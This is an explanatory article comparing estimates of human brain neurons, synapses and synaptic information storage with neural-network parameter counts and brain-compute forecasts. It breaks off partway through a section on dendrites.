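# Human brain synapse counts and neural network parameter counts

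## How many neurons and synapses the human brain has

The usual figures for the human brain are about 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells, and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion (10^14 to 10^15) synapses, the junctions across which neurons pass signals to one another. A neuron adds up the signals arriving at its synapses and, when the sum is large enough, sends a pulse along its outgoing fibre to other neurons. Synapses vary in strength, and learning can change their strength.

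Artificial neural networks, the programs behind present-day AI, are loosely modeled on this arrangement. Simple units pass numbers to other units, and each connection multiplies the number it carries by a weight. These weights make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, each about a word or part of a word. Engineers measure its computation in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and its storage in bits, each of which holds the answer to one yes-or-no question.

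Synapses and parameters are both adjustable connection strengths. People who want to know how large an AI system must be to match a person therefore often set one number beside the other, and forecasts of human-level AI have used 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in this way. Behind the comparison is the idea that a synapse is worth one parameter, which could be true or false in three senses:

- Storage: a synapse holds about as much information as a parameter.
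- Computation: reproducing what a synapse does to one signal takes about as much arithmetic as using a parameter once.
- Trained performance: a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses could, after training, do what a person does.

A synapse could store as much as a parameter and still differ greatly from it in the other two respects. But every version of the comparison needs a synapse count, and that count is less certain than you would think from how often it is repeated.

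### Neurons

For years textbooks said the human brain has 100 billion neurons. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traces published estimates from 3 billion in 1895 to 1 trillion in 1981, after which writers settled on 100 billion around 1991 without a study to support it. Anatomists had counted neurons in parts of the brain, but those counts were consistent with almost any total from 75 to 125 billion, according to *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells* (Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2009).

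Neurons are packed far more densely in some parts of the brain than in others, so a count from a few small samples does not scale up to a whole brain. The isotropic fractionator, a method Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005, avoids this problem by turning the tissue into an even mixture of cell nuclei. The anatomist fixes the brain in preservative, cuts it into large regions and grinds each piece in a detergent solution, which dissolves the cells but leaves their nuclei whole, one per cell. Shaking spreads the nuclei evenly through the liquid, and a dye that binds to DNA makes them glow. The anatomist counts the nuclei in a tiny known volume under a microscope to find their density, then multiplies it by the total volume of liquid to get the number of cells. To pick out the neurons, the anatomist adds an antibody against NeuN, a protein that most kinds of neuron carry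 in their nuclei and that glia, the brain's supporting cells, lack. The anatomist then checks at least 500 nuclei and multiplies the share with the label by the total number of cells to get the number of neurons. Counting one brain this way takes four to six weeks.

Azevedo and colleagues did this with the brains of four men, aged 50, 51, 54 and 71, and found an average of 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. About 69 billion were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that has a tenth of the brain's mass. The cerebral cortex had 16.3 billion, and the rest of the brain had under 1% of the neurons. The total is slightly low because the team left out the lowest part of the brainstem and because a few kinds of neuron have no NeuN.

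A sample of four brains gives only a rough estimate of the population average. Goriely worked back from the published mean, range and standard deviation to the four totals (78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion) and calculated how precisely they determine the average. The standard error is 8.1 divided by the square root of 4, or about 4 billion. With so few values, a 95% confidence interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way, so the interval for the average man is 73 to 99 billion neurons. In 2013, Andrade-Moraes and colleagues in Lent's laboratory had used the same counting method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84. They found 62 to 72 billion neurons per brain, and the same calculation gives an interval of 61 to 73 billion for the average. The women's brains were lighter than the men's, at an average of 1,291 grams against 1,509, and scaling for weight would close much of the gap.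 Among the five women, however, heavier brains did not have more neurons.

*Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) defends the figure and stresses how hard it is to study human brains after death, but recommends using the number with caution. Christopher von Bartheld, another specialist in cell counting, replied that brains naturally differ with age, sex, mass and life history, and that rough estimates are still useful, according to a summary in Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026). Goriely seems clearly right about the statistics, because nine brains, in two groups whose ranges do not overlap, cannot support an average to the nearest billion. The dispute hardly matters for a comparison with AI, because it spans less than a factor of two and the counterpart of a parameter is a synapse, not a neuron.

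### Synapses in the neocortex

A synapse is a contact between two cells, so dissolving the tissue with detergent would destroy it. Anatomists instead estimate the number of synapses by stereology, which uses counts from systematically sampled thin sections. Most of this work concerns the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain.

The standard count, from Yong Tang's group in Denmark, is an average of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex of five young men (Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues, *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex*, 2001). Their *Stereology of neuronal connections* (2003) describes the procedure and gives figures for each brain.

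The procedure requires the volume of the neocortex and the density of synapses in it. To measure the volume, the team cut one hemisphere into slices about 7 mm thick, laid a transparent grid of points over each slice, and counted the points that fell on neocortex. Each point represents a known area, and area times thickness gives volume. To measure the density, they took two small blocks at random positions from each of the four main regions of the neocortex and cut sections 50 to 90 nanometres thick from them for the electron microscope.

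Tang and colleagues photographed two neighbouring sections and counted only the synapses that appeared in one but not the next. Counting every synapse visible in a single section would have over-represented large synapses, because a random cut is more likely to hit them. A large synapse runs through more sections than a small one, but each synapse ends only once, so its size doesn't affect its chance of being counted. The team also measured how much the tissue had shrunk during processing and found a 22% loss of volume. Ignoring this shrinkage would have inflated the total by more than a quarter.

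After that correction, the density was about 280 million synapses per cubic millimetre. Multiplying this by an average volume of 590 cubic centimetres gives 165 trillion synapses. The totals for the five men ranged from 130 to 193 trillion. The team counted an average of 288 synapses per brain, so each one represents more than half a trillion others. Random sampling works even at such tiny fractions, and Tang and colleagues put the sampling error for a single brain at about 14%. Applying Goriely's formula to the five totals gives a 95% interval of roughly 132 to 197 trillion for the average young man.

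The other widely used figure, about 150 trillion, comes from *Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg et al., 2003). It does little to confirm the first figure, because Bente Pakkenberg also co-wrote the 2003 methods paper and the 150 trillion is probably rounded from the same data.

Tang and colleagues also divided their total by an earlier stereological count of neocortical neurons, about 24 billion, and got 6,940 synapses per neuron, the origin of the popular figure of 7,000. Dividing the same total by the 16.3 billion cortical neurons that Azevedo and colleagues found gives about 10,000 synapses per neuron.

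### From the neocortex to the whole brain

Forecasters usually want a synapse count for the whole brain, but AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for convincing measurements of synaptic density outside the cortex and found none. Its *Scale of the Human Brain* therefore scales up from the neocortex using two rough proxies, volume and energy use. The neocortex makes up about 80% of the brain's volume, so if synapses are proportional to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex. The neocortex uses about 44% of the brain's energy, so if synapses are proportional to energy use, the factor is 2.3. Starting from 1.4 × 10^14 synapses in the neocortex, this gives 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 for the whole brain. Starting from Tang's 165 trillion would raise the range to about 2.1 to 3.8 × 10^14.

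The volume proxy is flawed because the 80% rests on a neocortical volume of 1,006 cubic centimetres, while Tang and colleagues measured only 590. The difference is presumably white matter, the bundled fibres under the cortex, which contains few synapses. Mass figures from Azevedo and colleagues allow a rough correction. Cortical grey matter makes up 42% of the brain, and the cerebellum and remaining structures make up another 18%. If synapses followed those shares, the whole brain would have about 1.4 times as many as the cortex, which is still inside the range. The estimate therefore remains plausible, but it is an educated guess about everything outside the neocortex.

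Multiplying the brain's total number of neurons by the average number of synapses on a neocortical neuron gives an unreliable synapse count, because four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum. Most of those are granule cells, very small neurons with only a handful of inputs each. In 2015, AI Impacts found that Wikipedia had used this method, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each to get 7 × 10^14. With 7,000 synapses each, 69 billion cerebellar neurons would add 480 trillion synapses to the total, compared with 0.7 trillion if they had ten each. A single average would not describe the cerebellum well either, because it also contains Purkinje cells, which receive up to 200,000 synapses each.

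The figure of 10^15 probably comes from a similar multiplication, since 100 billion neurons times the "1,000 to 10,000" synapses that reference works give for a typical neuron is 10^14 to 10^15. It often appears without a source. Aberlin's *Special Delivery*, an editorial in the magazine *The Scientist*, says the brain has "a quadrillion synapses", and AI Impacts found a memory website that gives 10^14 to 10^15 with no citation. For 10^15 to be right in an adult, the rest of the brain would need about five times as many synapses as the neocortex, and no count supports that.

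Synapse counts can be hard to trace even when they have citations. The entry *Number of synapses in cortex* in BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological quantities, lists 3.6 × 10^14 synapses for the human cortex, based on 29,800 synapses per neuron. The 29,800 figure comes from a 2005 review by Roth and Dicke, which credits a 2002 paper by Rockland, but the database's curators could not find the figure in Rockland's paper.

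### Maps from the electron microscope

Connectomics, the mapping of neurons and their synapses from electron microscope images, provides a check that doesn't depend on a few hundred sampled synapses. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) maps a piece of the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, that surgeons had removed from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. The sample, H01, is 1.05 cubic millimetres, which *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* (Jain, 2024) compares to about half a grain of rice. The team cut the sample into 5,019 sections and took 326 days to image them.

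Software then found 149.9 million synapses. Proofreaders checked a selection of nerve fibres by hand and found that the software had missed 11% of excitatory synapses, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and 35% of inhibitory ones, which make it less likely to fire. About 3% of the software's detections were false. Allowing for these errors, Shapson-Coe and colleagues estimate that the sample contains 152.8 million synapses.

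That is about 146 million synapses per cubic millimetre. Over Tang's 590,000 cubic millimetres of neocortex, it comes to 86 trillion, roughly half of Tang's total. The region sampled does not explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues found about 270 million per cubic millimetre in the temporal lobe too. H01 includes some white matter, which lowers the density, but white matter would have to fill nearly half the sample to explain the whole gap, and most of the sample is cortex. Shrinkage does not explain it either. The volume correction in H01 is for compression by the knife, so if the tissue also shrank during processing, as Tang's did, the true density would be even lower.

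H01 is also short of neurons, which is a better clue to the difference. It has about 16,000 per cubic millimetre, a third fewer than earlier microscope studies of the human temporal cortex found. Scaling by neurons instead of volume removes most of that problem. H01 has 16,087 neurons, or about 9,500 synapses per neuron. At that rate, 16.3 billion cortical neurons would have 155 trillion synapses, very close to Tang's estimate. Some of the agreement is luck, because Tang's own figure of 24 billion neurons would give 226 trillion. The rest of the difference could be due to age, sex, epilepsy or its treatment, ordinary variation between people, or error in either method, and one sample from one person is not enough to separate these. Still, two very different techniques both put the neocortex at around 10^14 synapses, well below 10^15.

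The number of synapses per neuron has to be calculated by dividing by neurons alone. H01 contains 57,180 cells, but most are glia and blood vessel cells, and dividing by all of them would give a misleading 2,700 synapses per neuron. Neurons make up 28% of the cells in H01. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* (Plaza-Alonso, Alonso-Nanclares and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar share, about 30%, among more than 13,000 cells identified one by one in the temporal cortex of three people without neurological disease, so the low share is not peculiar to the H01 patient.

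Synapse density in animal tissue is no substitute for human data. The MICrONS project mapped a similar volume of a mouse's visual cortex, measuring 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres and containing more than 200,000 cells. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) reports 524 million synapses in this volume. A check against a hand-marked sample found that 96% of the software's detections were real synapses and that it had detected 89% of the synapses present. The density is around 565 million synapses per cubic millimetre, nearly four times that of H01. Applied to a human neocortex, it would give about 330 trillion synapses, twice Tang's total.

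Two connected units in an artificial network normally share one weight, but one neuron in the brain can make several synapses onto another. The most strongly connected pair in H01 had more than 50. In the automatic reconstruction, 96.5% of connections consist of a single synapse, but some repeats are missed because the reconstruction contains broken fibres. On one fibre that Shapson-Coe and colleagues corrected by hand, 28% of the partner cells received two or more synapses, though they chose this fibre for its strong connections. Counting each connection between two neurons as a parameter, rather than each synapse, should therefore give a somewhat smaller number.

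### Change over a lifetime

All these figures describe adults. The number of synapses rises steeply after birth, peaks in childhood and then falls as the brain prunes connections. Huttenlocher and Dabholkar (1997), cited in the National Academies' *In the Light of Evolution* (2014), put the peak density at around age 5. In *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex*, Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues (2011) studied spines, the small knobs on a neuron's receiving branches where most excitatory synapses sit. According to *Postnatal development of layer III pyramidal cells*, a marmoset study that compares its results with theirs, spine density in the type of prefrontal neuron they studied peaked at age 3, and pruning continued into the third decade of life.

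Synapse density can fall without any loss of synapses if the tissue between them grows. The two peaks also come from different techniques, and *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice* notes that each technique misses some synapses and counts others that don't exist, sometimes at unknown rates. There is little data on totals beyond the Wikipedia passage that AI Impacts quotes, which gives a three-year-old about 10^15 synapses and an adult 1 to 5 × 10^14. That would be a fall of between half and nine-tenths, but this estimate is no more trustworthy than the other round numbers.

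The number of neurons changes much less with age than the number of synapses. Pakkenberg and colleagues found that the number of neurons in the neocortex differs by less than 10% between the ages of 20 and 90. The standard synapse count comes from Tang's study of five men with an average age of 21.8. Pruning in the prefrontal cortex is still under way at that age, so their synapse numbers may not have stabilized yet.

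An artificial network usually has the same number of parameters at the end of training as at the start, but a brain's synapse count changes with age. The adult count is the natural comparison for a finished model. But children learn to talk with more synapses than adults have, so the childhood peak may be a better guide to how large a network must be in order to learn. Nobody has counted the synapses across a whole brain at that peak.

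## How much information synapses and people store

A synapse stores information in its strength, and the amount depends on how many reliably distinguishable strengths it can have. A synapse that could only be weak or strong would store one bit. Each doubling of the number of strengths adds another bit, so a synapse with 16 strengths would store four bits.

### Bits in one synapse

Synapses come in a continuous range of sizes, and some of the variation is accidental. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) estimated how much by comparing pairs of synapses that connect the same outgoing fibre of one neuron to the same receiving branch of another. Both synapses in a pair have the same history of incoming signals and of activity in the receiving cell. They would be identical if learning set their strengths with perfect precision,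 so any difference between them is a measure of its imprecision.

The team looked for such pairs in the rat hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming new memories. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of tissue and measured the volume of each spine's head, which is larger in stronger synapses. The block had 287 complete spines and ten usable pairs, and tissue from two other rats supplied seven more.

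For each pair, the team divided the standard deviation of the two volumes by their mean. The median was 0.083, which is the source of the often-repeated 8% difference in size. Small synapses matched as closely as large ones. Seventeen random pairs would match as well as the real ones only about once in 5,000 tries. For synapses that shared a fibre but sat on different branches, the figure was 0.39, and they were no more alike than synapses paired at random.

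The largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many distinguishable sizes fit into that range. They used a scatter of 8.3% for each size and required that an ideal observer could tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in research on perception. Each size is then about 17% larger than the one below it, so the number of sizes is log(60) / log(1.17), or about 26. Since log2(26) is 4.7, they concluded that a synapse can store at least 4.7 bits.

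The 69% threshold is lenient. An observer who just meets it is wrong almost a third of the time, but log2(26) is the right number of bits only if the sizes are never confused. Treating the scatter as random noise gives a rough corrected figure of 2.5 to 3.6 bits, depending on how one converts the scatter within a pair into the scatter of a single synapse. Errors in measuring the spines would bias the estimate downward, because they make synapses look less precise than they are.

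Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, from the same laboratory, reanalyzed the block in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), using a method that does not need the 69% threshold. They sorted 288 spine heads by volume into bins, each as wide as the typical scatter within a pair, and got 24 bins. If all 24 sizes were equally common, a synapse would store log2(24) = 4.6 bits. Some sizes are more common than others, which lowers the figure to 4.1 bits, with a standard error of 0.4.

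The new method is also less sensitive to extreme values. Adding one very large spine from an earlier study would raise the old count from 26 sizes to 39, but the new count only from 24 to 25. Even 39 sizes would correspond to only 5.3 bits, so an outlier affects the estimate in bits less than the number of sizes. The two analyses agree, but the second does not replicate the first because both use the same tissue.

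The reanalysis gives the scatter within pairs as 0.12 rather than 0.083, probably because it uses a different formula for the standard deviation. For two values, the usual correction for small samples multiplies the result by 1.41, which turns 0.083 into 0.117. If so, the two heads in a typical pair differ by about 17% of their average volume, twice the difference that press coverage described.

Spine size is only a stand-in for strength, and most hippocampal synapses often release no signal when a pulse arrives. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse with a 10% chance of release would have to average over about 1,300 pulses to reach the precision they observed, which takes 22 minutes at one pulse per second. The receiving neuron therefore can't read 4.7 bits from a single signal, whereas a computer gets the same value every time it reads a parameter.

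Size also leaves out any information held in a synapse's chemistry or short-term changes, and the measurements exclude synapses that are not on spines. Samavat and colleagues say the number of distinguishable strengths varies between parts of the brain and with a synapse's history. They had examined this variation within the hippocampus in *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus* (2022). Using 4.7 bits for every synapse in a human brain is therefore a large extrapolation from a few rats.

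### From one synapse to the whole brain

With that caution, Tang and colleagues' estimate of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex, at 4.7 bits per synapse, gives 7.7 × 10^14 bits, or about 96 terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes of eight bits each).

Older, cruder estimates give similar totals. AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* puts the brain's storage at 10 to 100 terabytes, citing a 2012 article by Forrest Wickman, who gave this as the range most computational neuroscientists favour. Wickman explained that 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, at one byte per connection, would store 100 terabytes. Guesses overall ranged from 1 to 2,500 terabytes.

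AI Impacts notes that its own count of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses would give 180 to 320 terabytes by the same method. It kept the lower range because it could not tell whether the neuroscientists disagreed about the number of synapses or about how much each one stores. It also lists reasons to doubt the method itself: a synapse may hold more or less than a byte, some synapses may store nothing, synapses may not be independent, and the brain may keep some information elsewhere. At 4.7 bits per synapse instead of the assumed byte, its count would give about 106 to 188 terabytes.

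The best-known figure is much higher. Terrence Sejnowski, a co-author of the 2015 paper, says in the Salk Institute's press release, *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* (2016), that the measurements "increase conservative estimates by a factor of 10 to at least a petabyte". Storing a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) at 4.7 bits per synapse would take 1.7 × 10^15 synapses, ten times as many as Tang's group estimated in the neocortex. Even the popular figure of 10^15 synapses would yield only 590 terabytes.

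The paper has no figure for the whole brain, and the release gives no synapse count. Sejnowski's wording suggests that the team multiplied a common estimate of about 100 terabytes by ten. But the tenfold increase is in the number of synapse sizes. Tom Bartol, the lead author, says in the release that there are "10 times more discrete sizes of synapses than previously thought", while the release puts storage per synapse at 4.7 bits, up from one or two. According to Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, researchers had previously recognized three sizes (small, medium and large). Three sizes can store 1.6 bits, so going from three to 26 roughly triples the storage.

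If the starting point was an estimate like Wickman's, the new measurement should have lowered it, because Wickman had already allowed eight bits per synapse. The petabyte figure looks like a mistake, though *Upgrading brain storage* (2024), the Salk Institute's release for the reanalysis, repeats the claim of a tenfold increase. Bartol was more careful, telling Scientific American that a precise measurement of the whole brain's capacity was "still a long way off".

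### How much people remember

Multiplying the number of synapses by the bits per synapse estimates how much information a brain could store, which may be far more than it uses. Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, instead measured what people retain in a 1986 paper, *How Much Do People Remember?*. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music or nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes to days later. Many of the tests were true/false or multiple choice, so even a vague memory would help. To remove the effect of good guessing, he compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material. He then converted the difference into bits and divided by the time spent learning.

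Landauer found that people stored about two bits per second for every kind of material. Over 70 years of 16-hour days, that comes to 3 × 10^9 bits, or under 400 megabytes. His own summary figure was around 10^9 bits.

*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reports that Landauer got totals of the same order with other methods. For pictures, he supposed that memory gives each one a random code. Short codes would often match by chance, making new pictures seem familiar, so he could use people's accuracy to estimate the code length, which came to 10 to 14 bits per picture. A large experiment by Brady and colleagues in 2008 led to an estimate of about 14,000 (2^13.8) distinguishable items, or 13.8 bits per item.

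These figures are the minimum information a person would need to pass the test. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* describes an experiment in which people saw 10,000 pictures and could then pick the familiar one out of a pair 83% of the time. The pictures in each pair were quite different, however, so remembering the gist might have been enough. People may or may not store much more detail than such a test requires.

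Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much information an English speaker must learn to know the language. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, with lower and upper bounds of 0.8 million and 41 million. Word meanings account for 12 million of this, assuming that a person knows 40,000 words and places each one along 300 dimensions of meaning at one bit per dimension. The sounds of those words take another 400,000 bits, and grammar takes fewer than 1,000. The estimate for meanings is very rough, since there is no accepted theory of what a meaning consists of. But even the upper bound is only 4% of Landauer's total of 10^9 bits.

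Landauer's rate also looks reasonable beside memory competition records. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, report that the record holder for memorizing binary digits recalled 1,467 after five minutes of study, or about five bits per second. They put the information rate of human behaviour in general at around ten bits per second. A skilled typist, for example, types ten characters a second, and English text carries about one bit per character because most letters are predictable. Someone who stored all ten bits every waking second for 70 years would accumulate 1.5 × 10^10 bits, or just under two gigabytes.

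### Why the two estimates are so far apart

Neocortical synapses could hold about 770,000 times Landauer's 10^9 bits and about 50,000 times that two-gigabyte ceiling. The neocortex has 164,000 synapses for every bit that Landauer's subjects could show they remembered.

Part of the gap must come from things that memory tests miss. Merkle points out that Landauer did not measure how much a person learns when learning to ride a bicycle. Paul Reber, a memory researcher at Northwestern University, told Scientific American that the brain also holds the information for speaking, moving and feeling, most of which people are not aware of. Landauer accepted a limit of this kind, and titled his 1988 reply to a critic *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

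But skills would have to contain hundreds of thousands of times as much information as memories to close the gap. Zheng and Meister doubt that unconscious learning adds much. They discuss experiments in which raising kittens among vertical stripes changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the full 180, and learning that fact perfectly takes log2(180/40), or about two bits. This argument is good for simple statistics such as the direction of lines, but much weaker for learning to recognize thousands of objects and faces, which nobody can describe so briefly.

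The kittens are also an example of redundancy. A fact that takes two bits to state can alter a great many synapses, because the visual cortex repeats similar circuits for each part of the visual field. The paired synapses in the rat hippocampus are redundant too. Bartol and colleagues found them useful because both synapses in a pair held nearly the same value, which means the second added almost no information. According to the Salk Institute's 2016 release, such duplicates occur about 10% of the time in the hippocampus. That alone would reduce the total only slightly, but because synapses are unreliable, the brain may also spread each memory over many of them.

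Reber favours a different explanation, that people never fill the space they have, and told Scientific American that the brain stores memories more slowly than people experience events. Recall tests cannot distinguish spare capacity from redundancy, since in both cases people remember less than their synapses could hold. Redundancy seems more likely to explain most of the gap, because there is direct evidence of it and because synapses that look unused may help make other memories reliable. Under either explanation, an AI system could hold what a person remembers with far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses.

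### Bits in one parameter

A parameter usually takes up 16 or 32 bits of computer memory, but a network cannot use all of them to store what it learns. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how many it can use in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained small language models on random sequences of tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorizing them. The better a model predicts a sequence, the fewer bits are needed to write it down with the model's help, and the number of bits saved is the amount memorized.

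The team gave each model larger and larger datasets until the total it memorized stopped rising. For models with 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters, the limit averaged 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 with 32-bit numbers. Doubling the memory for each parameter raised the amount it could store by only 9%. The largest of these models, in 16-bit form, could memorize about 25 million bits, or three megabytes.

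Other experiments give lower figures. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found about two bits per parameter when they trained models on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues with random labels and got 0.78 bits per parameter. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), a small set of extra parameters added to an existing language model stored two bits each, though longer training might have raised that. The result depends on the task, the network and the length of training, but all of these experiments gave between about 0.8 and 4 bits per parameter.

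The estimates of 4.1 to 4.7 bits per synapse and 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter are not directly comparable. Morris and colleagues measured how much training data a model retained, while Bartol and colleagues counted the settings a synapse can have. The equivalent count for a parameter would give its full 16 bits. Taken at face value, the estimates make a synapse worth a little more than one parameter, or up to six using the lowest estimate of what a parameter stores. If synapses lost as large a share of their nominal capacity as 16-bit parameters do, each would store about one usable bit.

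Nobody has run the equivalent of the random-token test on a brain, and even the theory is at an early stage. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) reports that no framework existed for measuring the information in a network's connections, and develops one for simplified memory networks.

### Does the wiring store information too?

The count so far covers only the information stored in a synapse's strength. In a standard artificial network, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, so the existence of a connection carries no information. A neuron in the brain connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, so the pattern of its connections could also store information.

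One back-of-the-envelope estimate from an online forum counts the bits needed to specify both a synapse's target and its strength. Picking one target from the 20 billion neurons in the cortex takes log2(2 × 10^10), or 34 bits. Adding 16 bits for strength, by analogy with a 16-bit neural network parameter, gives 50 bits per synapse, about three times as many as the parameter has. For 150 trillion synapses, the total would be 940 terabytes, which is close to the Salk Institute's figure of a petabyte, although this reasoning does not appear in the Salk release.

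The estimate is too high in several places. Measurements support 4.7 bits for strength, not 16. The 34 bits for wiring include the order in which a neuron's synapses are listed, which has no effect on the network. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses, ignoring the order removes nearly 12 bits per synapse, leaving about 22.

A larger problem is that a neuron can connect only to neurons its fibres can reach, and most of the cortex is out of range. If a neuron formed its 10,000 synapses with neurons drawn from a million candidates, the wiring would hold eight bits per synapse. With 100,000 candidates, it would hold fewer than five. At the density of neurons in the human sample that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped, a million candidates would occupy about 60 cubic millimetres of cortex, and 100,000 would occupy about 6. Strength and wiring together would then hold between 9 and 13 bits per synapse,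 which is comparable to the 16 bits a parameter occupies in memory. If distance were no obstacle, they would hold 27.

Only part of this capacity is available for learning. Genes and early development determine much of the wiring, and Zheng and Meister note that a change to one gene can alter the same connection in thousands of places. Their estimate of about 50 terabytes counts only synaptic strengths, but they call even that "a vast overestimate" because it assumes every combination of connections would produce a working brain.

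For wiring that does change with experience, *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* sets the upper limit on stored information at the logarithm of the number of places where a new synapse could grow. With ten possible partners within reach, the choice of partner would add 3.3 bits, bringing the total to eight bits with synaptic strength included. That limit applies to an ideal observer who can inspect each synapse directly. A neuron has access only to the signals it receives, so a brain may be able to retrieve much less.

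## Synapse counts in estimates of the computing power AI needs

Forecasters have mostly used synapse counts to estimate how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to do what a brain does. The most thorough attempt is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and looked for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for any cognitive task a person can do, given the right software, rather than the minimum needed. Similarly, a bridge containing 100,000 bricks shows that 100,000 are enough for a bridge, but someone may know how to build one with fewer.

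### Carlsmith's multiplication

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the operations needed to reproduce the brain's signalling. The largest part of that total is the product of three numbers. A spike is a single pulse from a neuron.

| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
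| FLOPs per spike through a synapse | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 | 10,000 |

The synapse count therefore accounts for one of the four powers of ten between the low and high totals. Using the narrower range from Tang's count, 2.1 to 3.8 × 10^14 synapses, gives 2 × 10^13 to 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The high figure is still 1,800 times the low one, so even a perfect synapse count would not narrow the estimate much.

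The firing rate has caused larger errors. Some older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second, which Carlsmith thinks is far too high because spikes use energy. He relies on a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, who put the average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes per second and found that 1.8 would require more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

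The low figure of one FLOP per spike comes from the simplest model of a synapse, in which each arriving spike adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's running total. A parameter in a plain artificial network takes about two FLOPs per use, a multiplication and an addition. The synapse needs no multiplication because a spike is either present or absent. At the low end, then, a synapse does about as much arithmetic per spike as a parameter does per use. The high figure of 100 FLOPs per spike allows for another researcher's estimate that it takes 40 FLOPs to model the rise and fall of a synapse's effect over 20 milliseconds, plus a margin for anything else the simple model omits.

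These estimates assume that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. A simulation that updated every synapse once per millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Whether synapses are updated every millisecond or only when a spike arrives affects the estimate far more than whether the brain has 10^14 or 10^15 synapses.

Carlsmith also estimates the computation needed to model when each neuron fires, which doesn't depend on the synapse count. For 10^11 neurons, a very simple rule applied every 10 milliseconds takes 10^13 FLOP/s. A model by Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces many known firing patterns takes 13 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s in total. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane, takes 1,200 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s in total. The *State of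 Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives a similar range, from tens of FLOPs per millisecond for simple neuron models to thousands for detailed ones.

This range matches the one for synapses, but that is weak evidence because Carlsmith says he did not choose his low and high figures independently. His estimate for learning also falls in this range. One common way of training artificial networks only about doubles the computation needed to run them, and he guesses that learning in the brain adds a similarly small factor.

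Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is below 10%. Multiplying the logarithmic midpoints of the three factors' ranges also gives 10^15. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives estimates scaled up from the retina, which don't use synapse counts. These run from 10^12 to 10^20 depending on how one models the retina, so they are too imprecise to be a useful check.

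### Does a synapse do more than one parameter's work?

The main reason to think so is the dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its signals. The simple model adds inputs together, but in a real neuron they can affect one another on the way to the cell body. NMDA receptors, proteins found at many excitatory synapses, pass more current when the membrane around them is already active, so the effect of one synapse depends on the activity of nearby synapses.

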